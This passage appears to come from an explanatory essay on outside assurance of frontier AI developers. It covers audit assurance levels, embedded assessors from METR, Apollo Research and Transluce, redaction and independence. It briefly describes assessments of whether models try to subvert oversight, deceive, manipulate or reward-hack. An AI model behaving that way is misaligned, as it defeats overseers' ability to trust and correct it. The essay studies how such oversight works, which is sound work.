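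Developers can have good reasons for silence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. If the company with 90 couldn't prove its score without revealing how it trained its model, it would stay silent, and so would the company with 30. Zero-knowledge proofs and protected hardware weaken this reason for silence when the claim is narrow, but they can't replace the internal documents and conversations that a broad judgment about risk relies on.

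People may not treat silence as a bad sign even when it is one. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory experiment in which players with low scores tended to stay silent, and the other players overestimated those scores.

Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. The refusal is weaker evidence than hiding a bad result would be, because the institute had not tested the model. Anthropic might have expected to do badly or had concerns about timing or security, and the refusal alone doesn't show which.

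### Limited and reasonable assurance

An assessor with access to private evidence can resolve some of this ambiguity, but readers need to know how thoroughly the assessor examined it. Accountants have standard wording for this. ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial statements, distinguishes two levels of assurance.

For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that a company complied with its policy in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work and concludes only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company's claim is materially wrong.

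At Zhao's invented firm, an auditor giving limited assurance might interview staff about email approvals and look up a few grants. For reasonable assurance, the auditor might match every delivery in March with a grant and test whether the agent could send email without using the gateway.

ISAE 3000 doesn't set detection probabilities for the two levels. Suppose the thorough audit would catch 95% of false claims and the lighter one 50%. A reader who thought a claim had a 10% chance of being false would lower that to 0.6% after a clean result from the thorough audit, but only to 5.3% after one from the lighter audit. The standard requires auditors to summarize the work they did, which helps readers judge how much to trust a clean result. Auditors who can't get enough evidence have to qualify their conclusion or decline to give one, much as Zhao's auditor returns "undecidable".

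### Assurance levels for frontier AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar scale, with four AI Assurance Levels, for the most advanced AI developers. The paper comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, who also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims. Level 1 covers audits of particular systems over a limited time. Level 4 calls for continuous checking that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditor. AVERI recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

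The levels describe how much a reader can rely on the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. A level 4 audit could find that a company is dangerous. The top level would also need evidence that the company can't control, such as independent records.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verification is premature because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and no company's claims cover all the important questions. Cotra, who works at METR, wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, testing their own hypotheses about risk and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Other experts could then judge the quality of their work, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly investigators.

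### The embedded assessors of late 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person team from METR employee-like access. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for the site InternetUA, quotes Anthropic's examples, which include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

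OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced agreements with four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside models). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay can prevent attackers from exploiting a flaw, but it can also leave users relying on the model before they learn of the flaw.

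| Assessor | Subject | Company's power over publication | What the assessor could affirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Redaction in preset categories, no veto | A judgment about overall risk |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight | Redaction and requests for delay | Whether it found such attempts where it looked |
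| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redaction and requests for delay | How well the tests capture known kinds of misbehavior |
| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | Agreed parts of alignment, safeguards and monitoring | Redaction and requests for delay | Findings about those parts |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can elicit it, and whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally. It will also examine whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behavior, which would help readers interpret a clean result by indicating how likely the team was to detect subversion. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the limits of its work.

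Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviors such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring. A favorable review would show that the tests capture these behaviors well, but not that any model is safe.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access in September. Many AI safety researchers say the program falls far short of this, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but also welcomes the choice of credible assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to hire them. The scope of access matters because assessors confined to certain systems can't rule out problems elsewhere.

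#### What assessors have been willing to affirm

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much an assessor's conclusion can vary with the evidence. In May 2026, METR declined to affirm Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research, because the report did not adequately support it (METR, 2026). METR later updated its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

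By November, METR had much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The conclusion about risk is stated positively, as in reasonable assurance, but no agreed standard sets how much work an AI assessor must do before giving such a conclusion.

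Another review shows why readers need to know what an assessor could see as well as what it concluded. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under older terms and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The review came out five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access, so a reader could easily have assumed that the reviewers had that access.

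#### What redaction leaves for the reader

Redaction can leave readers with a conclusion they can't check. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

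METR was allowed to disclose all this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Stating what was withheld makes silence much easier to interpret. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could state that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond the exceptions noted in the text. Readers can rely on the published evidence much more in that case than in the November one.

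Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought control over what auditors publish. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators.

#### Independence

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR relies on access that Anthropic could withdraw. Gyges (2026) makes this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and adds that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to these companies and that it shares a building with employees of AI labs. Gyges argues that many METR staff might fail to meet the independence rules for accountants.

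METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public, which is some evidence that it is independent. Readers could learn nothing from an assessor's favorable findings if it would never publish unfavorable ones. But a few disagreements don't show what METR would do if a finding threatened a major release and METR's own access.

Another conflict of interest arises when a developer pays its evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet.

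### The case against requiring more proof

Heavier requirements would take money and time that developers could spend on safety research. They would also burden small companies more than large ones. A $5 million audit would take 5% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $100 million, but only 0.05% if it were $10 billion. Large companies might welcome the rules as protection from smaller rivals. Regulators could reduce this problem by applying the strictest rules only to the largest computing clusters, as Baker and colleagues suggest, and by funding shared tools and auditors. A small company with a very dangerous model would still need a thorough audit.

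Each additional assessor creates another way for secrets to leak. METR proposes tiered disclosure, in which some information goes only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. This limits leaks, but the public must then trust whoever sees the evidence. Cryptographic proofs require less trust, but only for narrow claims.

Outside assessment can also create false confidence. A well-known assessor's name may reassure people who never read that it spent six weeks on one set of tests. Clear statements of scope and method would help, as would evidence that others could reproduce. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. But false confidence is also a problem without assessors, because people then rely on the developer's own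 claims.

### Who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing?

Zhao's firm lost an hour of its authorization log in a storage migration. How suspicious this is depends on how often honest firms lose such records. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the firm broke its policy. If firms that break the policy lose the relevant log half the time and honest firms lose it 5% of the time, the loss raises that chance to 53%. If both kinds of firm lose logs equally often, it stays at 10%.

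US federal courts make a similar distinction. A judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them.

The burden of proof is a separate question, and it determines what the firm may do while the answer is unknown. In the United States, a drug company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. Some AI safety advocates want the same rule for AI developers, who have more money, staff and information than outside evaluators. The potential harm also matters. If releasing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as wrongly delaying a safe one, delay is the better choice whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 1%.

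Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced model is safe in general, so a strict version of this rule would amount to a ban. Some people would accept a ban on the most dangerous models. For other models, regulators could limit the burden to narrower duties that a developer can meet, such as registering safety tests in advance, keeping logs and giving outsiders regular copies of the tree heads. A developer that failed to keep a required record would have to repeat the test or keep extra safeguards in place.

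This division is fair when the developer controlled the record, because outsiders could not have backed it up. It would be unfair to hold a developer responsible for gaps in someone else's records, such as the model calls that a provider failed to return in Dai and colleagues' experiment. Zhao's firm controlled its own log, so it should not be allowed to claim that a person approved every email in March. It could still make that claim about the emails whose records survived, if it disclosed the missing hour.
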